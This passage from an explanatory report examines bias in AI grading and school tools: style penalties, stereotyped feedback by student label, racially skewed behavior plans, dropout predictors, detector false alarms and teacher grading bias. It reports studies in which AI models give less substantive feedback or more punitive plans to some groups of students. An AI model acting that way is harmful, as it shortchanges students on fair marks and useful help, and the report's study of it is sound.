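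Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate informal language with poor work, because formal writing dominates their training data and casual writing comes largely from social media and forums. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Real students might also lose fewer marks than the study found. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and their informal versions may be more extreme than what students hand in. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise, so part of the penalty may be for content. Both models also date from 2024. Still, the study is the clearest evidence that style alone can lower an AI mark, and that an instruction to ignore style may not be enough.

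### When a grader should penalize language

A lower mark for poor English is fair if the test is meant to measure English. For example, *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) describes a 40-mark creative writing task in a mock English GCSE, one of the exams that most students in England take at 16. The mark scheme gives 24 marks for content and organization and 16 for technical accuracy, which covers vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation. A student still learning English may well score lower on those 16 marks, and an AI grader that reports this accurately isn't biased.

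It would be unfair to deduct marks twice for the same weakness. Suppose a story deserves 18 out of 24 for content and 6 out of 16 for accuracy, a total of 24 out of 40. If the grader also lowers the content mark to 15 because of the spelling, the student gets 21. A teacher who sees only the total can't tell this has happened, and Fox and colleagues asked for a single number in their prompt.

Their results do suggest that AI can mark this kind of work well overall. On 899 English answers that two examiners had each marked, GPT-5.5 agreed with the examiners more closely (a QWK of .75) than the examiners did with each other (.65). However, Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, the answers came from the company's mock exams, and the English test had only eight questions. They also give no results by group, so the double penalty remains possible.

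A test of whether students understand photosynthesis should give full marks for a correct explanation, even if it has missing articles and odd prepositions. Language should affect the mark only when the marker can't work out what the student meant. Even then, a lower mark reflects a lack of evidence about the student's understanding of the science, and a teacher who could ask the student a question might well raise the mark. History and psychology essays are harder to classify, because a clear argument is part of what they test but a wide vocabulary usually isn't. Rubrics should specify which aspects of language count towards the mark, but they often don't.

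### Guessing who wrote the essay

An LLM might also infer something about the writer and let that affect the mark. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' GPT-4o study, which found larger scoring errors for non-native writers when the model had correctly guessed their language background. GPT-4o guessed the language background of almost every writer. It guessed gender for only 4 to 14 percent of essays, depending on the topic, but those guesses were usually right.

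GPT-4o guessed correctly whether a writer was a native speaker 82 percent of the time on average. About 90 percent of the essays came from native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been right more often. GPT-4o did worse than this baseline on five of the six topics. It did better only on distance learning, which had by far the most non-native writers. On that topic it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for always answering "native".

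GPT-4o guessed whether writers were non-native and scored their essays in separate sessions, so the guesses themselves could not have affected the scores. A simpler explanation than different treatment of writers it recognized as non-native is that some essays contain many signs of a second language, which make the writer easy to identify and the essay hard to score. The model would then be reacting only to the phrasing, as Llama and Qwen did in the style experiment. The pattern also varied by topic, since correctly identifying a writer as non-native went with larger errors on three topics but smaller ones on mandatory extracurricular activities.

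None of this rules out the possibility that inferred identity affects marks. Yang and colleagues point out that Kwako and Ormerod found traces of students' demographic background in XLNet's internal layers, but a model can contain such information without it affecting the scores. The explanation may make little difference to the student, since the mark is wrong either way. It matters more to a school that plans to remove names from essays, because removing them changes neither the phrasing nor what a model can infer from it.

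### Training data and the people who scored it

An AI grader trained on human-scored work may score English learners' writing badly if few of its training examples came from them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, using 21 short-answer questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each scored 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained four versions of the BERT language model on equal numbers of answers. The four training sets contained only English learners' answers, only other students' answers, equal numbers of both, or the natural mix, in which about 15 percent came from English learners.

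With about 30,000 answers from English learners available per question, the choice of training set made almost no difference. The human scores had a median gap of 0.54 points between English learners and other students, and the four versions of the model had gaps of 0.52 to 0.55. Even a model trained without any answers from English learners scored them about as the humans did.

Guo and colleagues also report no significant change in the gap for questions with about 1,000 such answers. But there were only five of these questions, and their statistical test can't reach significance with so few, even if the gap grows on every one.

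The training set mattered more for the ten questions with only about 200 answers from English learners:

| Source of the scores | Median accuracy | Median gap between English learners and others |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | 0.49 |
| BERT, natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
| BERT, only other students | 74% | 0.43 |
| BERT, equal numbers | 76% | 0.37 |
| BERT, only English learners | 54% | 0.14 |

The last row is the worst result, even though it looks the fairest, because a model that is right barely half the time can't separate good answers from bad ones and so can't separate the groups either. The model with equal numbers narrowed the gap by a quarter without losing accuracy, but Guo and colleagues could not tell whether it had treated English learners more fairly or just given the other students lower marks.

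These results are evidence against the simple theory that leaving English learners out of the training data lowers their scores, at least for short science answers. They aren't conclusive, because the BERT model that Wang and colleagues trained on a small sample from the same test widened the gap in top scores.

The human scores in the training data may be the more serious problem. Raters might, for example, give English learners half a point less than other students for equally good answers. The model isn't given the writers' identities, but it can learn that answers with missing articles ("a", "the") tend to score lower, and it will then take points off any such answer. The raters' bias against a group becomes a penalty on a way of writing, which also affects students outside the group who write that way and spares English learners who don't.

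The conditional gap can't reveal bias copied from human markers, because it treats the human scores as correct. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated essay grader showed no bias of its own against English learners but did reproduce the bias in human scoring. Guo and colleagues found no distortion themselves, but they also treated the human scores as correct. An LLM that grades from a prompt alone doesn't learn bias from a school's past marks, although sample essays with unfair scores could reintroduce some of it.

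### Essays and questions with definite answers

Most of these causes can have more effect when the criteria are vague. Yeadon and colleagues' physics study shows how much the type of task matters. The same five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) marked exam and textbook questions as well as the essays, and three of them also marked graphs that students or AI had produced with code.

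| Task | Rank correlation between AI and human marks |
|---|---|
| University exam questions, no model answer | .61 to .69 |
| School and textbook questions, with model answer | .82 to .89 |
| Graphs | .84 to .91 |
| Short essays, no marking guide | −.01 to .15 |

The essay result doesn't prove that the models were bad at judging essays. Five human markers had read the same scripts, and the average correlation between any two of them was only .05, so there was hardly any agreed order for the AI to match. Sample essays cut the average error of the models' combined mark from 13.4 points to 3.2, because the models then gave roughly the marks that people give. The AI's ranking of the essays got no closer to the human one, so the models were no better at identifying which essays deserved those marks.

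When a question has a definite answer, a marker can check the answer and ignore the prose. That probably explains why Jadhav and colleagues found almost no style penalty in math and programming. Checking answers this way also makes the marker dependent on the answer key. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models deliberately wrong solutions, the average error of the combined mark was 32 percent of the available marks, compared with 13 percent when they gave no solution. In five cases, every model gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

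Language can still affect marks even when the models have a correct key. They sometimes rejected explanations that were physically sound but phrased in unexpected ways. Nine answers that had earned full marks from humans got zero from all five models, and the number rose to twelve when the models had the official solution. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in this part of the study, so the results don't show whether marks differ between groups of students. But a student who explains the physics correctly in unusual English could run into the same problem. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the only significant penalty outside essays was for non-native phrasing in math answers, where Qwen took off an average of 0.4 points.

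## Does AI advice change with who the student is?

AI advice often changes with who the student is. In most of the studies so far, the AI grader saw only the essay and could at most guess who had written it. Teachers who want useful comments may tell the AI more, such as a student's name, reading level or disability, and software connected to a school's records may add such details automatically. Researchers test whether these details matter by keeping the work the same and changing only the description of the student. The comments then change in ways that often follow stereotypes. Scores change less consistently, and a name alone has less effect than an explicit label.

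### One essay, thirteen sets of comments

The most detailed experiment on comments is *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), from Stanford University. It used 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders from the PERSUADE collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers told four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment on each essay as a middle school English teacher would. Each model did this once with no information about the student and 12 more times, each time with one sentence added about the student, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student has a learning disability designation". This produced about 31,000 sets of comments.

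To compare so many comments, Tan and colleagues counted words. Suppose "evidence" appears 200 times per 10,000 words when the prompt calls the student white, and 100 times when it calls the same student Black. The odds of meeting the word are then about twice as high in the first set. To see whether chance could explain this, one takes the logarithm of the ratio and divides it by its standard error, which is large for rare words and small for common ones:

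z = 0.70 ÷ 0.122 ≈ 5.7

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty. If the counts had been only four and two, the ratio would be the same but z would be just 0.8. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the estimates for rare words, ignored words that appeared fewer than 30 times, and dropped words about the essay topics. From the words that differed significantly in more than one model, they kept the 20 most distinctive for each description. The table lists some of them.

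| Description (and what it was compared with) | More common | Less common | Sample comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving (high-achieving) | spelling, error, unclear, should | compelling, potential, strengthen | "This sentence is unclear and contains a spelling error." |
| English learner (no description) | language, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | "The correct spelling is 'technology'." |
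| Learning disability (no description) | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | analysis, argument, reasoning | "try splitting this sentence into shorter ones" |
| Black (white) | powerful, excellent, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | "Your personal story is powerful!" |
| Hispanic (white) | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, claim, reasoning | "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar" |
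| Asian (white) | respect, academic, culture, polished | evidence, claim, confusing | Capitalize "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail" |
| Female (male) | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | specific, explain, data | "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | let's, great, interesting, love | nuanced, structure, clarity | "Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point." |

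When the prompt called the student white, male, motivated or high-achieving, the models wrote more about evidence, structure and precision. The comments for Hispanic students resembled those for English learners, although nothing in the prompt suggested that the student was learning English. When the prompt called the student Hispanic, one comment on the essay gave family responsibilities as an example of other things a student might have to do.

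Some descriptions changed the comments much more than others. Tan and colleagues measured the share of words in each comment that came from the list of 20, again leaving out topic words and common words like "the". Calling the student an English learner raised the share of English-learner words from 4.9 to 8.7 percent. Calling the student Black raised the share of words from the list for Black students from 1.0 to 2.9 percent, but calling the student white also raised it, to 1.4 percent, so part of the effect comes from mentioning race at all. The change for girls was small, from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. These increases are partly built in, because the researchers chose the words for being more common under those descriptions and then measured them in the same comments, so the figures are better evidence of how large the shifts are than of whether they exist.

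The vocabulary also depended on the assignment. For race and gender, only 24 to 38 percent of the top words were the same for the community service letters as for the Mars essays, compared with 63 to 72 percent for achievement, learning needs and motivation. Tan and colleagues note that many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. Still, the word "powerful" may not appear in comments on other kinds of assignments, such as lab reports.

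Newer models may react less to a student's stated gender. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 school essays. To compare the comments on two versions of an essay, they converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the distance between them. When the prompt stated the author's gender, only the GPT and Llama models changed their comments by more than chance would explain. But all six models reacted when the researchers swapped gendered words inside the essay, even though many of those words referred to other people, such as the writer's mother. Changing male words to female ones changed the comments more than the reverse. The distances don't show which comments were better, but when Du and colleagues read them, they found that comments on the female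 versions were more controlling and left the writer less freedom than those on the male versions.

### Why more praise can hold a student back

Two students could hand in the same letter to the principal and get different feedback. One learns that her personal story is powerful, while the other learns that his second claim needs an example and that he hasn't answered the obvious objection. She may well feel better about her letter, but he knows how to improve his. If this happens on every draft for a year, he will have had far more practice at building an argument.

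Tan and colleagues found that AI gave less criticism and more praise to students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. They connect this to earlier research that found human teachers overpraising minority students' work and holding back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The Hechinger Report quotes Tanya Baker, head of the National Writing Project, who worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. English learners got plenty of correction, but it was about spelling and verb tenses, so they too received less help with their reasoning.

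The experiment doesn't show how much harm this does, because no students read the comments or revised their essays. Encouragement might get a reluctant writer to attempt a second draft. Some of the missing criticism may not have mattered much, since "grammar" and "spelling" also became rarer in comments for students described as Black, along with "evidence" and "claim".

The comments written without any description of the student are also a poor standard to return to. About 11 percent of their words came from the list for low achievers, and calling the student high-achieving cut that share to about 6 percent. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the default comments were rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Most students might get more useful comments if their teacher described all of them as excellent.

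### Scores and hints about background

Scores can change too. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, describes an early experiment by Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac, who gave ChatGPT identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, family income and school. Mentioning race raised the score, but Black and white students' scores did not differ significantly. When the descriptions were less direct, students described as coming from low-income families or public schools scored lower than those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

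*Racist or just biased?* (Warr, Mishra and Oster, 2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5 also gave lower scores to a student who "attended an inner-city school." The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid bias when a prompt mentions race, but not when it only hints at race, though they say they cannot prove it. As they argue, "inner-city school" can hint at race, but it also hints at poverty, and the experiment can't separate the two.

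The same difficulty affected their next test. In *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) asked models to score and comment on a short piece about preparing to study. They changed one word, so that the student listened to classical music in one version and rap in the other. The scores differed, and they concluded that the models were racist. Readers objected that classical music has associations of its own, including a popular belief that it is good for the brain. When Warr and colleagues replaced classical with country music, the effect disappeared. Across five models, the largest difference was 1.7 points out of 100, in favor of rap. They still think generative AI reflects society's racism, but accept that the music test is complicated evidence for it. The result with classical music was unfair in any case, because a student's taste in music shouldn't affect the mark.

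Some of the clearer effects involve family income. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a test with two versions of the same math work. In one, the student's mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, and other problems mention a Tesla and violin recitals. In the other, she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain, and the problems mention a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Both versions had four of six answers right and should have scored 67 percent. Eight models graded each version 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General version 10 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

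The other five models gave both versions 100 percent. They had missed the two wrong answers, so their scores couldn't reveal a bias. *GenAI and Equity*, Warr's slides on the same test, reports average scores of 97.2 and 95.8 for the two versions. Those scores were about 30 points too high, an error far larger than the gap between them. All 30 repetitions used the same pair of worksheets, so they show that Gemini 2.0 Flash reacted very consistently to those details, but not that it would react the same way to other signs of class.

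Income also affected how models explained problems. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that four models gave more complex explanations of math and science problems to students with high-income profiles than to those with low-income ones, in both American and Indian settings. On one set of Indian questions, GPT-4o mini's explanations for high-income students were 0.43 grade levels harder to read. Race, gender and caste made no significant difference in most conditions. Simpler explanations may help struggling students, but family income is poor evidence that a student is struggling.

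### Two names, one behavior plan

Many teachers would type a student's first name into a chatbot, even though most don't mention that a student is poor. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, warned that AI tools for teachers can show bias when they write plans for individual students. Its researchers had tested the behavior-plan tools in Google's Gemini and in MagicSchool, a popular platform for teachers. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, they entered the same prompt, about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans. Each set was split evenly between girls' and boys' names.

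Gemini's plan for "Annie" recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha" it recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For "Kareem" it advised the teacher to define expectations and teach replacement behaviors, but did not mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Across the whole sample, Common Sense Media found the plans for Black-coded names more punitive and those for white-coded names more supportive. *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025) reports that the answers for Black-coded names were also shorter and less helpful.

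Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, told Prothero (2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*) that the individual plans for Black-coded names seemed pretty good when he read them. He noticed how they differed from the plans for white-coded names only when he compared the two full sets.

Even a good teacher can't catch this kind of bias by carefully reviewing each plan. Suppose a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80 percent of plans for white-coded names and 60 percent of plans for Black-coded names. If a plan for Kareem doesn't mention it, the omission is almost no evidence of bias, because one in five plans for white-coded names would leave it out too. Generating a second plan for an imaginary Connor wouldn't help much, since plans vary from one run to the next even with the same name. With 50 plans for each group, about 40 of the plans for white-coded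 names and 30 of those for Black-coded names would recommend positive reinforcement. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. With ten plans for each group, the gap would be about 8 to 6, which could easily be due to chance.

Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result. That is a reason for caution, but it is hard to know how strong a reason. In the example above, a company that generated only ten plans per group would usually find nothing significant even though the bias was real. But a sample of 100 plans with one type of student is also fairly small, and a reader looking for harsher language may find it. A published count of which plans contained which advice, scored by people who couldn't see the names, would be much more convincing than either side's general statement.

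While it ran more tests, Google nevertheless turned off the Google Classroom shortcut that asked Gemini for behavior strategies. MagicSchool pointed out that it tells users not to enter students' names. In the Stanford experiment, Black-coded names also increased the wording typical of the "Black" label, though less strongly and less consistently than the label itself did.

Common Sense Media still advises schools not to write behavior plans with AI, and not only because of names. It also objects that the tools have little information about the child and can't assemble months of observations from several adults. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini for schools found in January that the software would still draft special education plans and notices removing a student from school without the information such documents need.

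### What the software knows about the student

Tan and colleagues argue that an AI tool can receive information about a student's identity even if the teacher doesn't type it. They accept that teachers might seem unlikely to write "The student is Black" before asking for comments on an essay, which is the obvious objection to the Stanford study. But a school's learning management system, the software that holds assignments and grades, may also hold a student's race, language status, special education needs and past results. If the school connects an AI tool to that system, some of this may go into the prompt. The student's writing can also give clues to identity, as the XLNet and GPT-4o studies found.

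It is unclear how often platforms pass on such data, because most don't disclose what they send to the model. In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), Lena Phalen, one of the Stanford researchers, says that nobody outside these companies knows what access the tools have once schools integrate them. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds to a label, but it doesn't show how many students are affected. Labels such as "English learner" and "learning disability" are the most realistic worry, because teachers have a legitimate reason to mention them and they produced some of the largest changes.

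Hiding everything about the student would not be sensible either. In its review, Common Sense Media complains that Gemini for schools treats a sixth grader like a high school senior and writes at about an 11th-grade level for everyone. In *AI Teacher Assistants*, a separate page of advice, it tells teachers to share information about students' learning needs and challenges. Tan and colleagues also think adapting to a student may be better than ignoring differences, provided teachers can see what the software is doing and why.

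The AI's advice depends largely on whether the teacher describes the student's category or the student's work. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids background details. Instead, she might say that a student usually writes one to three sentences for a short answer and that the goal is four or five, which gives the AI specific information to use. "English learner" covers both a child who arrived last month and one who writes fluently but mixes up prepositions, so a model given only that label has to rely on its associations with the term.

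*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, supports this distinction. The researchers had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as an experienced school counselor. The models read 900 short case descriptions and answered multiple-choice questions about college, honors classes, discipline and similar decisions. Each model saw every case with 14 different social labels and once with just "a student", which produced 243,000 answers on a scale of 1 to 4. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the average answer for a label and the average for "a student".

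With vague descriptions, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", the average bias was 0.19 points in either direction. With concrete facts, such as a grade average of 2.8 and attendance of 88 percent, it fell to 0.07. Family income had the largest effect. When the models were given only the label, their recommendations for life after graduation were 0.59 points less ambitious for low-income students than for "a student" and 0.39 points more ambitious for affluent ones, a gap of almost one point on a scale that spans three.

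Differences by race didn't follow a simple pattern. When the label was the only information about a student, the models favored Asian students and Black girls in college advice but rated Hispanic boys lower for extracurricular activities and gifted programs. When the case described a student in vague negative terms, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", they rated nearly every labeled group higher than the unlabeled student. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that the models were in effect defending these students against the criticism. The same tendency may have produced the extra praise in the Stanford comments.

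A teacher who wants AI advice on what a student should do next can apply this by entering the student's grades and attendance and leaving out the family's income. Such facts reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the records may themselves reflect unfair treatment. For example, a student whose teachers report him more readily for misbehavior will have a worse disciplinary record for the AI to read.

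### Dropout warnings

Unlike chatbots, early-warning systems send teachers advice without being asked. Wisconsin has long run one, the Dropout Early Warning System, for students in grades 6 to 9. The system, which is not an LLM, compares each student with past students on measures such as test scores, attendance, discipline and changes of school. It estimates the student's chance of graduating on time and labels the student as low, moderate or high risk. The model has also used race and family income to make these estimates.

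The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, examined the system in *False Alarm* (2023). When the system predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. A 2021 internal state analysis had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

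Yet *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. Both findings can be true. Suppose that 100 students each have a 30 percent chance of not graduating and another 100 each have a 10 percent chance. A system that estimates these chances perfectly and flags anyone at 30 percent or above will flag the first 100. About 70 of them will graduate, so about 70 percent of its warnings will be false alarms. If most of those 100 students are Black, most of the students it wrongly flags will be Black too.

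Who ends up worse off from unequal error rates depends on what the school does after a warning. If it provides a tutor, a student flagged by mistake gets some extra help, while a struggling student the system missed loses out. If teachers respond by expecting less of flagged students, a false alarm harms the student it flags. The 42-point difference could therefore mean more support for Black students or more stigma.

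Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between two risk labels. These students are nearly alike except for the label, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the warning. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The researchers also argue that because the students at greatest risk are concentrated in the same places, Wisconsin could direct help just as efficiently by using information about schools and districts, without labeling individual children.

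In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2024) trained several common kinds of model on national data to predict whether American college students would earn a degree. Among students who earned one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19 percent of Black and 21 percent of Hispanic students, compared with 12 percent of white and 6 percent of Asian students. Among those who did not, the models wrongly predicted success for 65 percent of white and 73 percent of Asian students, compared with 33 percent of Black and 28 percent of Hispanic students. Using these predictions to turn applicants away would mainly hurt Black and Hispanic students, while using them to offer tutoring would more often overlook white and Asian students who needed it.

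### False accusations of using AI

Wrongly flagging an honest student's work as AI-written has no such benefit, and the student may lose a grade and a teacher's trust.

In a 2024 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, 20 percent of Black teens said that a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-written, compared with 7 percent of white and 10 percent of Latino teens. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and some who did use AI may have denied it. The question also doesn't separate a detector's mistake from a teacher's suspicion. Even a detector that was equally accurate for everyone could produce this gap if teachers ran Black students' essays through it more often or believed the result more readily.

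The best-known evidence that detectors themselves can be biased comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors labeled 61 percent of them AI-written, while they classified American eighth graders' essays almost perfectly. Many detectors of that period looked for predictable wording because LLMs tend to choose likely words, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the false alarm rate fell to 12 percent.

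Some detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one on texts of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and the best of them, Pangram, had false alarm rates close to zero. The 61 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current products, though a school may well use an older or free one. The test also compared types of text rather than groups of students, so the false alarm rate could still be higher for English learners even if it is low overall.

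Even a low rate of false flags adds up over a school career. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest essays from one group and 3 percent from another. If the errors were independent, a student who wrote 40 essays would have about a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag in the first group and a 70 percent chance in the second. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because students keep much the same style from one essay to the next. More students than these figures suggest would never be falsely flagged, while a few would be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher might take the repeated flags as proof of cheating.

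## Are teachers fairer when they grade alone?

Teachers who grade alone aren't reliably fair either. In several studies they marked some groups of students lower than others for the same work. The gaps were usually small, and other studies found no gap or one that favored minority students. Researchers mostly judge AI graders by how far their marks differ from human marks, but a biased AI grader could still treat students more fairly than their teachers do. Two studies that tried AI alongside instructors in university courses can't show whether this happens, because neither compared students by race, gender or language.

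### What AI could improve

The argument for AI begins with how much teachers differ from each other. Dagorn, Parkes and Prati (2026), in *Teachers' leniency*, had more than 1,600 French secondary school teachers rate the same fictitious student transcripts. About 40 percent of the variation not explained by differences between the transcripts came from some teachers being consistently more generous than others. Most of the teachers thought they were more lenient than their colleagues, so many strict ones probably don't know it. The percentage may not apply to marking essays, which is a different task from rating transcripts.

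One teacher's standard can also drift. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found that work graded later in a sequence got lower grades at a large public university that used Canvas, a learning management system. According to Wang's summary of the study, later work also got more negative and less polite comments. Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, so students with surnames late in the alphabet tend to be graded last. KQED reports that students with surnames from U to Z got about 0.6 points less out of 100 than those from A to E.

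Teachers also know their students, which can bias their marks. *Assessing knowledge or classroom behavior?* (Ferman and Fontes, 2022) compared teachers' marks with blind marks on high-stakes tests in Brazil that covered the same material, and found that teachers raised the marks of well-behaved students and lowered those of badly behaved ones. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) points to the related halo effect, in which a teacher's earlier experience of a student influences later marks.

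An AI grader that receives only the essay and the rubric can't be influenced by the student's past behavior. If it scores each essay separately, it also won't get tired partway through the pile, as a teacher might. The first advantage depends on keeping the student's name and history out of the prompt. Even then, the AI can still penalize the writing itself, for example for non-native phrasing.

### One story, two brothers' names

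David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, tested whether a name alone changes a mark. In an experiment he describes in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, 1,549 US teachers read a short handwritten story, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about his weekend. The boy's brother was named Dashawn in one version, suggesting a Black family, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one. Teachers first rated the story without any criteria, on a seven-step scale from far below to far above grade level. They then rated it again with a four-level rubric that described how well the writer recounted an event.

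On the vague scale, about 35 percent of the teachers who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with 30 percent for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. With the rubric, the gap vanished, and about 37 percent gave each version one of the top two levels. White teachers showed a gap of about 8 points on the vague scale, while teachers of color showed no evidence of one. Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes, but these did not predict who graded unequally.

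The matching figures are weaker evidence for rubrics than they appear. With roughly 775 teachers per version, each comparison has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the gap on the vague scale is only just statistically significant, and there could still be a gap of a few points on the rubric. Every teacher used the rubric second, and Quinn acknowledges that its smaller number of levels might have affected the result. The teachers also had no deadline and did not know the child. If the finding holds in classrooms, though, clearer grading criteria could give a school some of the fairness it hopes to get from AI.

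### The same exam with and without a name

In Finland, two people mark the written answers on the high school exit exam. The student's own teacher marks them first and sees the student's name. An external examiner, chosen at random, then sets the official mark without seeing the name or the school. Both follow the same detailed rubric, so any difference between their marks can't come from the student's answers.

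In *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants*, Sahlström and Silliman (2024) found that, relative to other students, immigrant students got marks 0.06 standard deviations lower from their teachers than from the blind examiners. If exam scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be about one point. Nearly all of the gap came from high-performing immigrant students. It was largest in subjects such as literature and foreign languages, where teachers have the most discretion, and close to zero in math. Immigrant students take more foreign language exams, and the gap was smaller when Sahlström and Silliman compared students within the same subject.

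The true gap may be larger than the measured one. The examiners could see the teacher's mark, and anchoring would have pulled their marks toward it. They might also have penalized non-native grammar themselves, which the comparison can't measure. But the teacher's mark was only a preview for the student, and teachers may grade differently when their marks count.

The median teacher showed no bias, but the average was slightly negative because a minority of teachers were clearly harsher on immigrants. A student's treatment therefore depended a good deal on their teacher. The overall gap is about as large as the gap in XLNet's marks between Black and white students with equal human scores (0.07 standard deviations). The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an AI grader's group gap is not necessarily bigger than those already present in ordinary teachers' marking.

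### When teachers favor minority students

German teachers, by contrast, appear to grade students from immigrant families more generously than other students with similar test scores. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) compared school report grades with anonymously scored national tests taken by fourth and ninth graders between 2008 and 2018. The samples had 92,937 students in German and 81,022 in math. Students who were born abroad, or had a parent who was, had lower grades and lower test scores than others. But the gap in grades was smaller than the gap in test scores, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in math. That is about 0.2 grade points on Germany's six-point scale.

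Bredtmann and colleagues found that about half of this difference arose because minority students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading. The rest was larger among teachers who said they demanded much less of weaker students. Majority students from poorer families were also graded more generously. Such generosity can help a child get into an academic school but can also mislead the family about how much the child has learned.

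The German result is less direct evidence than the Finnish one because grades and tests measure different things. Oral participation counts for about half of a German report grade, and a student who speaks well in class may do badly on a written test. Some of the apparent generosity could be credit for skills that the test didn't measure.

Errors in test scores can also create the appearance of bias against a group. Suppose two students both score 70, one from a group that averages 80 and one from a group that averages 60. The first is more likely to have scored below their usual level, and the second above it. A teacher who knows both well might correctly rate the first student higher, but a researcher who compares students with equal test scores would call this bias. Bredtmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu that corrected for this problem in American data and found that teachers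 rated Black students higher than white students with the same test performance. Unreliable reference marks can inflate an AI grader's conditional group gap in the same way, so part of XLNet's small gap may not be bias either.

Some experiments find no grading bias. Bredtmann and colleagues mention a 2011 Dutch experiment in which teachers graded the same work no differently when it came from a minority student. *Discrimination in track recommendation but not in grading* (Kisfalusi, Hermann and Keller, 2024) found that Hungarian primary school teachers discriminated when they recommended students for different types of secondary school, but not when they graded. Replacing those teachers' grading with AI would not have addressed the discrimination in their recommendations.

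### AI and instructors in political science

Direct comparisons of AI with instructors mostly test whether AI can do the instructor's job. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials in four undergraduate classes in 2023/24, where 271 students wrote 3,080 short answers. For each question, the instructor marked and commented on about ten randomly chosen answers. GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, graded the rest using a prompt that included the instructor's marked answers as examples.

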